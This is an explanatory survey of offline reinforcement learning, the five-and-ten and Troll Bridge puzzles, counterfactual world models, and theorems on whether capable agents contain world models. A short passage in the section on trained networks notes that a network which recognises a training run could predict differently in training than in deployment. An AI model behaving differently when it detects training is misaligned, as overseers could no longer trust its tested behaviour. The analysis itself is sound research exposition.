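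Fujimoto and colleagues also studied small problems in which the agent keeps a table with a separate value for each action in each state. They proved that Q-learning from a log then finds the best policy for an imaginary environment where every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value. The "prediction" for an untried action is therefore the number the programmer first put in the table. A network instead predicts the value by generalising from other actions.

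### Staying close to the data

Fujimoto and colleagues designed a method, BCQ, that avoids relying on these predictions. It trains an additional network to generate actions like those recorded in similar states, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest predicted value. They proved that in environments with finitely many states and no randomness, a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as whoever produced the log when starting from any state in the log.

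Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the values instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training error, so that the network minimises

α (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the recorded actions) + usual error,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For a well-recorded action, the usual error keeps the value close to what the log supports. An untried action has no such anchor, so the penalty pushes its value down regardless of what the action is worth. On many benchmark tasks, the resulting policies earned two to five times as much as those from earlier methods.

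Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is at most its true value. For simplicity, they assumed that the data contain every action in every recorded state, so the theorem doesn't directly cover actions that nobody tried. Even if it did, a lower bound would protect the agent from overestimating an action without predicting what the action pays. With a log of only $5 choices, CQL would push its estimate for the $10 option below 5, and would do the same if that option paid $1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial, already described the method as too conservative and prone to excessive underestimation.

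### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

Conservative methods are still used, mostly where experiments are dangerous or expensive. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses CQL to train an agent that retrieves policy documents for prior authorization, the approval that health insurers require before some treatments. An untrained agent couldn't be allowed to experiment in healthcare, so this one learned from a log. The log included episodes with random choices, which improves coverage. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the conservative approach further.

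The basic difficulty is still that an agent can improve on the actions in its log only by considering alternatives, and it can't verify the values of those alternatives (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Ni and colleagues tried dropping the conservatism. Their simplest test had two slot machines and a log containing only plays of the first, which paid out half the time. They trained an ensemble, a group of networks that learn separately from the same log, and its members disagreed roughly ten times more about the second machine than about the first. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always played the first machine, however good the second was. An agent without the penalty, trained on the whole range of the ensemble's predictions, learned to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. Trying the second machine reduced its winnings a little when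 that machine was worse and increased them a lot when it was better.

The ensemble had no data on the second machine. Its members made different predictions because they generalised differently, and no record could have shown which was right. The difference was useful because it marked the second machine as worth testing, and the test supplied the evidence.

This was harder to achieve in robot simulations. The agent practised in imagined rollouts generated by the ensemble, and each rollout stopped when the ensemble's members disagreed too much. When Ni and colleagues set a stricter limit, so that rollouts stopped earlier, scores fell to almost zero on 16 datasets because the agent severely overestimated its values. A long rollout helps because the agent adds up the predicted rewards along the way and relies on an estimated value only at the end. If γ is 0.99, an error in that final value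 shrinks to 99% of its size after one step and to about 8% after 256 steps. However, the predicted rewards must be accurate, and a policy trained in a learned model can also exploit the model's errors.

The method set new records on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On average, it scored slightly below the best conservative method on simulated walking (80.1 against 83.6) and far below the best comparable method on mazes (28.8 against 64.9). Coverage seems to explain much of this pattern. On medium-quality data, the method was among the best on five of seven datasets with moderate coverage but only three of fifteen with narrow coverage. The researchers chose some settings by testing the policies in the real environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only a log.

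Methods had also saturated the standard tasks in D4RL, one of the two suites Ni and colleagues used, by 2024, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), which uses the harder OGBench suite instead. On an OGBench task where a simulated humanoid crosses a giant maze, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports 3% success for a method that updates its values one step at a time, 78% for one that spans several steps, and 93% for the paper's own method. All three learned from the same log, so success depends on how many estimates a method stacks on top of each other as well as on the log's coverage.

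*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from an overlapping group, argues that an agent that will keep learning after deployment should treat untried actions as uncertain rather than bad. Once an action's probability has fallen almost to zero, the action is hard to recover, even if it would have turned out well. The paper applies this to language models, citing evidence that reinforcement learning often mainly reweights behaviours a model already has. As with the $10 option, an answer that the model almost never produces almost never receives a reward. The paper also acknowledges that relaxing conservatism brings back overestimation, and that preventing it by other means is still an open problem.

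### The five-and-ten problem

In the cases so far, the agent lacked data about an option. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they should reason, has a related puzzle in which the agent knows everything about the situation, including its own source code, and still makes a false prediction about the action it doesn't take.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe it in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it can work out in advance that it will take the $10, what should it conclude about taking the $5? Ordinary conditional probability gives no answer, because

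P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

requires dividing by zero when the agent is certain not to take the action.

An agent that reasons by logical proof has a worse problem. Suppose it must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it first spends a long time searching for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This rule looks safe because the $5 doesn't pay more. The problem comes from the statement S: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0."

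1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, since 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is also true, but only because standard logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own source code.
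5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". So S does have a proof.
6. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. The second half of S is logically true but useless as an interventional prediction, since taking the $10 bill would have paid $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a result a spurious counterfactual. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent makes the proof correct by acting on it.

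The example depends partly on the agent's asymmetrical rule. An agent that looks for any proofs about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that the $10 bill pays 10. But if the environment is harder to predict, a spurious proof may be shorter than the genuine one.

A little uncertainty about which action it will take doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its probability of going right isn't zero, so dividing by that probability works. But its prediction for going right describes what would happen to a damaged agent, and it may keep going left for that reason alone.

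### Can random exploration fix it?

An obvious remedy, which worked for the greedy agent, is to have the agent sometimes take each action at random, so that its predictions for that action can rest on experience. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it can, it may learn that taking the $10 bill pays well when it is exploring, but not change its prediction for when it isn't.

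The agent also needs to explore often enough. *musings on exploration* points out that dividing by a rare action's small probability magnifies errors. If the estimate of P(outcome and action) is off by 0.001, the conditional probability is off by 0.002 for an action the agent takes half the time, but by 0.1 for one it takes 1% of the time.

The deeper objection is that an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off, so she learns from the experiment that stealing is profitable. But if she were disposed to steal, the interviewer would see that in her code and wouldn't hire her.

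*Troll Bridge*, Demski's post presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, extends the objection. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay and gain 0. If it crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the version with exploration, the dumb reasons are crossing at random and crossing because the agent's logic is inconsistent, so a consistent agent that crossed deliberately would be safe.

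An agent that accepts logical proofs still refuses to cross the bridge. Suppose it could prove that crossing loses 10. Since it can also prove that staying gains 0, it would cross only at random or because its logic was inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge in both cases. So if the agent could prove that crossing loses 10, crossing would lose 10, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Demski adds that one kind of learning agent might cross safely many times, then find this proof and never deliberately cross again.

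### Replies to the troll

One reader replied that the agent's reasoning seemed sane, because an agent should stay put if crossing would show that its logic is broken and broken agents get blown up. Demski answered with a chess analogy. To judge a move, you have to work out what would follow from it without first assuming that you must be insane to play it. Otherwise, you may avoid the move only because you never play it.

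One could also reply that any agent can be defeated by an environment designed to punish it. Demski partly accepts this for ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which do no logical reasoning. Suppose such an agent has a learning rate of 0.1. If its starting value for crossing is −1, it crosses only when exploring, gets blown up each time, and lowers the value to −1.9, then −2.71, and so on towards −10. If the starting value is 5, it crosses deliberately, and the value rises towards 10. An occasional random crossing then lowers the value only from 10 to 8. Demski finds this example less troubling than the original because the result depends on the starting value, whereas the original agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. Still, the first agent learns something false about deliberate crossing from its exploration.

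In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski also argued against forcing agents to explore, because an agent that tries everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. He preferred agents that try new actions when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by experimenting. This avoids some disasters, but it makes exploration depend on the agent's existing predictions. An agent that was confident enough in its value of 0 for the $10 option might never test it. Demski expected that any guarantee of learning would have to assume that the agent doesn't believe in traps, which are actions with irreversible bad consequences.

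Demski proposed distinguishing what the agent would infer on learning that it had crossed from what it predicts would happen if it crossed. He argued that these two expectations should agree in situations that actually arise, because otherwise the agent could be offered a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose. But they could differ inside a hypothetical argument. A supposed proof that crossing is bad would then not have to stop the agent from crossing, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail. Demski wrote that he hadn't yet constructed such a system.

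### What carries over to trained networks

The logical part of the puzzle mostly doesn't apply to trained networks. Some language models can write proofs, but neither they nor game-playing networks choose actions by searching for theorems about their own code. Division by zero doesn't arise either, because a network that takes an action as input will produce a number for it however unlikely the action is. The number may be meaningless, but Löb's theorem doesn't fix its value, and different training could change it.

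The feedback loop does carry over. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, in which an agent predicts that an action will go badly, avoids it, and so never receives the feedback that would correct the prediction. The greedy agent that values the $10 option at 0 is in this position, even though it uses no logic and has no self-knowledge. Exploration is a good remedy for it, because the option pays $10 whether the agent chooses it at random or on purpose.

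The concern about recognising exploration probably applies here too. If a network's input reveals that it is in a training run where actions are partly random, it can learn to make different predictions in training than in deployment. Accurate predictions in training would then be weak evidence that its predictions in deployment are accurate.

The security guard's problem arises wherever something in the environment responds to the agent's policy and not just to its individual actions, such as an opponent who has studied a game-playing network's habits or a customer who stops trusting an unreliable assistant. One random bluff may succeed because the opponent expects honesty, but frequent bluffing would teach the opponent to call. Random trials of single actions can't measure this effect, so the agent or its developers would have to run the changed policy long enough for others to react.

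## Can a network say what would have happened in the same event?

Seeing the result of an action gives an agent new evidence about hidden conditions. Suppose a boat can run its engine for ten seconds at high or low power. Across the currents it might meet, it travels an average of 10 m at high power and 4 m at low power. One day it uses high power and travels 13 m. It probably had a current behind it, which would also have helped it at low power. So 4 m was the best forecast for low power before the trip, but the result suggests that the boat would probably have gone farther than that.

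The forecast of 4 m is an interventional prediction, which a network can learn from good records. The distance the boat would have covered that day at low power is an individual counterfactual, which also depends on how the two actions' outcomes are related in a single event.

### Two worlds with identical records

*Counterfactual World Models* gives a very simple case. Each event has a hidden number U, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Action a always produces the outcome Y(a) = U. For another action, a', there are two possible worlds:

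- In the matching world, Y(a') = U.
- In the mirrored world, Y(a') = 1 − U.

If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Both actions therefore produce evenly spread outcomes in both worlds. Each event adds only one action and its outcome to the log, so logs from the two worlds have the same distribution, however long they get. But suppose the agent takes action a and gets 0.9. Action a' would have given 0.9 in the matching world and 0.1 in the mirrored world.

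This problem is separate from confounding and poor coverage. The two logs would still look alike if the agent chose its actions by coin toss and tried each a million times. A larger network would only fit the same two distributions more closely. If someone doesn't know which world they are in, ignoring the 0.9 and guessing 0.5 for a' gives an average squared error of 1/12, and no other rule guarantees a lower error in both worlds.

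A network trained in either world would give the same answer, so a correct answer would be correct by accident. The answer therefore isn't a grounded prediction, which must be correct because of how the network learned it.

A generative model can predict what would have happened in the same event, but fitting the data does not guarantee that the prediction is right. The model produces outcomes by transforming random noise. Given an observed outcome, we could work backwards to the noise that would have produced it, keep that noise, and change the action. But training only pushes the model to match the distribution of outcomes under each action. One model might turn the noise value 0.9 into the outcome 0.9 for a', while another might turn it into 0.1, and both would match the data perfectly. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that, in general, the noise can be relabelled separately for each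 action without changing any prediction that the data could test. This ambiguity disappears only when the environment has no randomness.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, reaches a similar result. It concludes that records can determine the average effect of switching from one action to another, but not how often the switch would make things worse. In both worlds above, switching from a to a' has an average effect of zero. If higher outcomes are better, the switch never does harm in the matching world but does harm in half of all events in the mirrored world.

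### Reusing the surprise

A simulator can show what would have happened in the same event under a different action, because it can run both actions under the same hidden conditions. Without a simulator, we have to assume how the two actions' outcomes are related. For example, we could assume that an event in the top tenth of outcomes under one action would also have been in the top tenth under the other. This would let us estimate the other outcome, but we couldn't confirm the assumption from any log.

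The method in *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the hidden disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the action. Let μ(a) be the network's ordinary prediction for action a, averaged over disturbances, and let y be the observed outcome. The estimate for the alternative action is

ŷ(a') = y + μ(a') − μ(a).

For the boat, this gives 13 + 4 − 10 = 7 m. The boat went 13 m, which is 3 m further than predicted, so the method adds 3 m to the 4 m predicted for low power.

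This works because the outcome is a sum, m(a) + q, where q is the contribution of the disturbance. The prediction μ(a) is m(a) plus the average of q. Subtracting the prediction from the observed outcome leaves the amount by which q exceeded its average in this event, and this amount is the same for both actions. The disturbance doesn't have to be identified, since a 3 m push from the current and a 3 m push from the wind lead to the same answer. The paper also proves that no other rule is exact in every world where disturbances simply add.

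Now suppose the water was still and the boat went further because its engine delivered 1.3 times the usual thrust, which carried it 1.3 times as far. At high power it travels 1.3 × 10 = 13 m, as observed. At low power it would have travelled 1.3 × 4 = 5.2 m, but the correction still gives 7 m. The corrected forecast is 1.8 m too far, while the original forecast of 4 m was 1.2 m too short, so the correction made the prediction worse.

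The direction of the comparison matters. If the same boat had used low power and travelled 5.2 m, the correction would predict 5.2 + 10 − 4 = 11.2 m for high power. The true distance is 13 m, so this prediction is also off by 1.8 m, but the uncorrected forecast of 10 m would have been off by 3 m.

### Separate forces and short steps

In many physical systems, there is reason to expect disturbances to add, at least roughly. For example, a propeller and a current both push a boat, and neither directly changes the other's force. The current can still affect the difference between the two actions, but only indirectly, because high power takes the boat to a different place, where the current may be slightly different.

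That indirect effect takes time to build up. Let s be the state, ε the disturbance and h the length of the step. If the action and the disturbance act through separate forces, the new state is

s + h [v(s, a) + b(s, ε)] + remainder,

where v is the rate of change due to the action and b is the rate due to the disturbance. The remainder contains all the interaction between them, and its typical size is at most Ch² for some constant C. When we subtract the results of two actions, the term in b cancels. What is left is h[v(s, a') − v(s, a)], which the network can predict, and the difference between two remainders. The correction's typical error (its root mean square) is therefore at most 2Ch².

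Halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the disturbance's effect on the outcome, so the correction accounts for a growing share of that effect as steps get shorter. For short steps, no method that has only ordinary records and one observed outcome can guarantee a noticeably smaller worst-case error. The theorem doesn't give how short a step has to be for a particular boat or robot, because C depends on the system and can't be determined from ordinary records.

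### Tests in simulators

The researchers tested the correction on rendered images from physical simulators. Each simulator applied a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target position. Image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, processed each frame. The researchers used publicly released encoders, mainly DINOv2 and MAE, with frozen weights. They trained a predictor on ordinary transitions, in which only one action is taken. To score the counterfactuals, they reran the simulator from the same state with the same disturbance but a different action. They never gave the predictor these reruns.

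The score, R², is the percentage of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that a method explains. These are the results with the MAE encoder:

| Simulator | Predictor alone | Exact simulator, outcome not observed | Predictor with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38% | 49% | 86% |
| Ball in a cup | 42% | 51% | 94% |
| Reaching arm | 45% | 50% | 96% |
| Carrying liquid | 42% | 51% | 95% |
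| Underwater vehicle, 8,000 episodes | 31% | 52% | 74% |
| Underwater vehicle, 128,000 episodes | 47% | 52% | 94% |

With the MAE and DINOv2 encoders, the correction raised scores on the first four simulators from 38–46% to 86–96%. For the underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% took sixteen times as much data. With four other encoders, scores on the first four simulators were 81–95%, excluding one case in which the disturbance was too hard to recover from the images.

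The exact simulator in the third column averages over all possible disturbances, so it shows the best anyone could do without seeing the outcome. Its scores are close to 50% because the researchers set the disturbances to cause about half of the variation. With weaker disturbances, seeing the outcome would have helped less. The improvement seems to come from information about the particular event. When the researchers gave the method an outcome from the same starting state but a different disturbance, its scores fell to between −15% and 6%. A negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

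These figures also depend on extra labelled data. The researchers applied the correction to physical quantities, such as joint angles, which a separate network trained on labelled frames estimated from the encoder's output. Applying the correction directly to the encoder's output doesn't require these labels, and gave 73–94% on the first four simulators. On the underwater vehicle, it reached only 66–72%, even with the larger dataset.

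Another test was hindsight planning. After an event, the planner had to find a different action that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. For the boat that travelled 13 m, the goal might be a mooring at 7 m. The original forecasts of 10 m for high power and 4 m for low power both miss it by 3 m, but the correction raises the low-power forecast to 7 m. In the simulators, planners with the correction succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the same predictors without it. A planner with the exact simulator but no access to the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. With two more attempts at the same event, the corrected planners reached 51–97%.

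The correction helped with later actions only when the disturbance lasted. When the same fault persisted over three steps, the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, success changed by −4 to +6 points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4–15 points, presumably because it carried over the predictor's own mistakes.

### Where the correction fails

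When the disturbance multiplied the robot hand's commands, as in the example of the engine with 1.3 times its usual thrust, the corrected score fell to about −12%, compared with 41–42% for the predictor alone. A better predictor wouldn't have helped much, because the correction still scored −1% with exact averages from the simulator. When the disturbance was halfway between adding and multiplying, the correction was still useful, scoring 66–71%.

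Contact between objects also breaks the assumption. In a task where a pusher moves a block, a small disturbance can determine whether the two touch under one command but make no difference under another. The correction scored between −44% and 6% on the block's motion, even with exact averages, while ignoring the outcome would have scored 20–39%.

Whether the correction works also depends on what is measured. It was exact for the sine of the underwater vehicle's pitch but harmful for the cosine, which is the same whether the nose points up or down by a given angle. It also fails on raw pixels. If a current shifts a boat in the picture, adding and subtracting whole images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

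Even with a current, the correction can be much less accurate if the current varies sharply from place to place. The researchers simulated a boat whose alternative headings ended about one boat length apart. When the smallest eddies were five boat lengths across, the correction, computed with exact averages, had 8% of the squared error that came from ignoring the outcome. When they were 1.25 boat lengths across, it had 49%.

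Ordinary records can reveal some of these problems. For example, if a disturbance multiplies the command, outcomes vary more at high power than at low power. But equal variation doesn't rule these problems out. In the mirrored world, outcomes vary equally under both actions, yet the correction would have four times the squared error of a prediction that ignores the observed outcome.

All of this evidence comes from simulators, and most of it covers a single short step. The method also needs records free of confounding, because a confounded μ would give the wrong difference between the two actions.

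### Learning from edited experience

Individual counterfactuals could also help an agent learn. Suppose an agent earns 12 in a lucky episode, compared with an average of 5, but every other action would have earned 13 in that same episode. The agent's action was slightly worse than the alternatives, even though it looks good compared with the average. Luck therefore makes it harder to work out how much of a result is due to a particular action, which is known as credit assignment.

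*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by editing past experience. Its model takes a recorded episode and predicts how it would have gone with other actions under the same random events. The average return of these edited episodes is the baseline for judging the real one. In the example above, the baseline would be 13 instead of 5.

This method uses a link between outcomes that records don't contain. Kim and colleagues prove that the agent's updates are still correct on average if the model has the wrong link, provided that it has the right probabilities for each action separately. Take the two worlds from earlier, where a and a' are equally good on average. A model with the matching link always gives a difference of 0 between them. A model with the mirrored link gives differences anywhere between −1 and 1, but these average out to 0 over many events. The wrong link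 therefore doesn't bias learning, but it can add considerable noise. The variance of the mirrored differences is 1/3, twice what the agent would get by comparing two unrelated events.

So an agent can use these edits to improve its average behaviour even if none of them reliably describes what would have happened in that episode.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles that appear at random. They trained a diffusion model on ordinary recordings to predict the next frame. To edit an episode, they worked backwards from the real frame to the noise that would have produced it, then generated a new frame from that noise with a different action. The edited frames kept the obstacles mostly in place and had about a quarter of the pixel error of frames generated from scratch.

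Agents trained on the edited episodes hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained on episodes that the same model imagined from scratch. The second figure varied by about 14 points across the fifteen training runs, so a few bad runs may account for much of the gap. Evidence from simpler tasks is more consistent. In a game where the agent had to match a number while random noise disturbed its reward, the counterfactual method kept working as the noise increased, while the standard methods got much worse.

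Editing a recording can be easier than imagining an event from scratch because the model can copy the obstacles and only has to predict what the jump changes. This advantage disappears when the recording contains no information about the relevant chance event. For example, an agent that declined a gamble may not find out whether it would have won. Kim and colleagues also assume that the random events at each step are independent, which excludes a current that lasts for the whole trip.

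### Do agents need this in order to choose?

Individual counterfactuals are mainly useful after the event. To find out whether the 13 m trip was a bad decision or bad luck, the boat's operator needs to simulate a low-power trip in the same current, because a simulation in a different current wouldn't answer the question, however realistic it was. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this requirement the same-world constraint.

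An agent choosing in advance usually wants the action with the best average result. The average difference between two actions is

E[Y(a') − Y(a)] = E[Y(a')] − E[Y(a)],

and each term on the right depends on one action alone. The link between their outcomes drops out, so interventional predictions are enough. This remains true if the current lasts from one trip to the next. The earlier 13 m is then useful evidence, but the agent can treat it as part of what it has observed and make a better interventional prediction for the next trip.

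Simulating both actions under the same hidden conditions can still reduce the number of simulations an agent needs. Yang and colleagues show that if the outcomes of two actions have a correlation of 0.9 across shared conditions, the variance of the estimated difference falls to a tenth of what separate simulations would give. The average difference the agent is estimating stays the same.

Some work with "counterfactual" in its title is about choosing actions in advance. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) address models that predict realistic images but barely distinguish between actions with different results. In a maze where the corridors look alike, for example, turning left and turning right may lead to almost identical views of different places. Zhou and Zhang trained a model to represent such futures differently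 in its hidden activations. Its success rate was 78.9% in the maze, compared with 67.3% for the best rival model, and 74.6%, compared with 65.1%, in a task where a robot pushes an object that may be out of sight. The training used labels from the simulator's hidden state, which the rival models didn't receive, so some of the improvement may be due to the labels. The model's predictions are interventional, and Zhou and Zhang don't claim to recover the link between outcomes in a single event.

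The exception is an agent whose choices depend on more than average outcomes. The planner designed by Yang and colleagues rejects a switch to a new action if that action would too often do worse than the current plan under the same conditions. To estimate how often, their model infers hidden properties such as mass and friction from an observed push, then predicts what another action would have done to the same objects. The estimate therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how the hidden properties affect each action. With a 10% limit on harmful switches, such a planner should allow the switch from a to a' in the matching world and reject it in the mirrored one, although the two worlds produce identical records.

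## Must a capable agent know what its actions do?

Interventional predictions are enough for choosing well, but they may not be necessary. An agent might also choose well by habit, or by reacting to what it sees. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. A proof that he was wrong would let us infer from a network's competence that it has a world model, without looking inside it.

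An early attempt was the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy always responds to the same state in the same way. This result is much weaker than the claim people often take from the theorem, that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy as the model, but the policy could assign the same action to every state. For example, if heading east were best everywhere on a river, a boat with its rudder tied in place would, by their interpretation, have a model of the river.

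Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out the environment's transition function from its choices.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always observes the state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far.

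The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of several of these simple goals, called sub-goals, in order. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might satisfy its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

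An agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. This condition doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or built.

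### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to state s', and the true probability is 0.3. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to take action a in state s ten times. The agent achieves the first alternative if at most k tries lead to s', and the second if more than k do. Its first action commits it to one of the two.

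After that, the agent can't influence how many tries lead to s'. It can always get back to s for another try, because every state is reachable and there is no deadline. Its best chance of success is therefore a binomial probability:

P(at most k) = Σ_{r ≤ k} C(10, r) × 0.3^r × 0.7^(10 − r)

| k | At most k | More than k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

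A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The estimate is the switching point divided by the number of tries, here 3/10. We don't have to carry out the ten tries, because we only need the policy's first move under each goal. Repeating this for every combination of s, a and s' gives the whole transition function.

The estimate is fairly rough with ten tries. A perfect agent would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.259 and 0.355. With 100 tries, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to about 0.296 to 0.306.

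An imperfect agent may pick the worse alternative when the two are nearly equal. With δ = 0.1, it still has to choose "more than k" at k = 2, because the other alternative's probability, 0.38, is only 62% of 0.62. Its switch at 3 fits probabilities from about 0.250 to 0.365, a slightly wider range than for the perfect agent.

### The error bound

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

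|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the opening move uses one more, so depth 50 allows 24 tries.

Even a very unreliable agent must know a lot about what its actions do if its goals are deep enough. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one has δ = 0.99. If it maintains that rate for goals up to a depth of about 45,000, the bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is still 0.03, because with that many tries the wrong alternative almost never succeeds unless k is very close to the expected number.

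The bound is much weaker for rare events. At depth 50 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.01 can be as large as 0.02, so the agent might treat it as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept this and suggest that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

### Testing the procedure

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They gave the agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience collected by a policy that acted at random, and trained ten agents on each amount. Then they queried the agents with goals of various depths and compared the extracted transition function with the real one. These are some of the average errors:

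| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 50 made little difference. The remaining error is presumably due to what the agents haven't learned rather than how they were questioned, since 500 steps allow an average of only five tries for each action in each state.

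The agents did not meet the theorem's condition. They failed completely on some goals at every depth and with every amount of experience, so their worst-case δ was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that value. Richens and colleagues found that the extraction still worked, with an average error that fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth to which an agent could keep its average failure rate at 4%. The theorem's bound scales with depth in the same way.

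However, the appendix describes the agents as model-based. Each one learned an explicit model of the transitions from its experience and used it to plan for whatever goal it received. The appendix doesn't mention a neural network. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so recovering the transition function was a real test of the procedure. But the experiment doesn't show that a network trained without a model acquires one, because these agents were built to learn one. The data were also close to ideal, because random actions avoid confounding and give good coverage.

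### Agents that care only about the next step

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if nothing can be inferred from its policy about how probable any single transition is.

Suppose a boat will reach its mooring at the next step with probability 0.7 if it heads east and 0.3 if it heads north. An optimal agent heads east, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. Heading east would still be optimal if they were equal. The proof generalises this last case. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

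The agent still knows something about its actions. In an environment where its actions differ, it has to pick the best one for each possible goal. But a ranking of actions contains less information than a prediction of what they would do, and a network could store the ranking as a habit.

Longer goals reveal more because repeated tries let us offer alternatives with many different odds. We can get the same effect in a single step by adding a lottery. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that can bet either on an event that may follow a given series of actions or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances run from 0.05 to 0.95, an agent facing an event of probability 0.7 should prefer the event to seven of them. A perfect agent's choices then reveal the probability to within 0.05 (as a root mean square error), even if the event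 is only one step away. A single bet on whether the event will happen reveals only whether its probability is above or below one half.

### Random policies and simpler goals

Many trained agents choose partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could choose between "at most k" and "more than k" by coin toss every time. Its choices would reveal nothing, yet it would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent.

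An agent with a lower failure rate must choose the better alternative more often than the worse one. In the example with ten tries and a probability of 0.3, an agent with δ = 0.1 must choose "more than 2" at least 74% of the time at k = 2, and "at most 3" at least 78% of the time at k = 3. We can therefore look for the value of k at which its majority choice changes.

The guarantee is looser than before. For N tries, the error is at most

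√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.19 with 25 tries and 0.05 with 250, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes interprets the difference as a trade-off, in which an agent can mix several strategies to avoid learning exactly which one is best.

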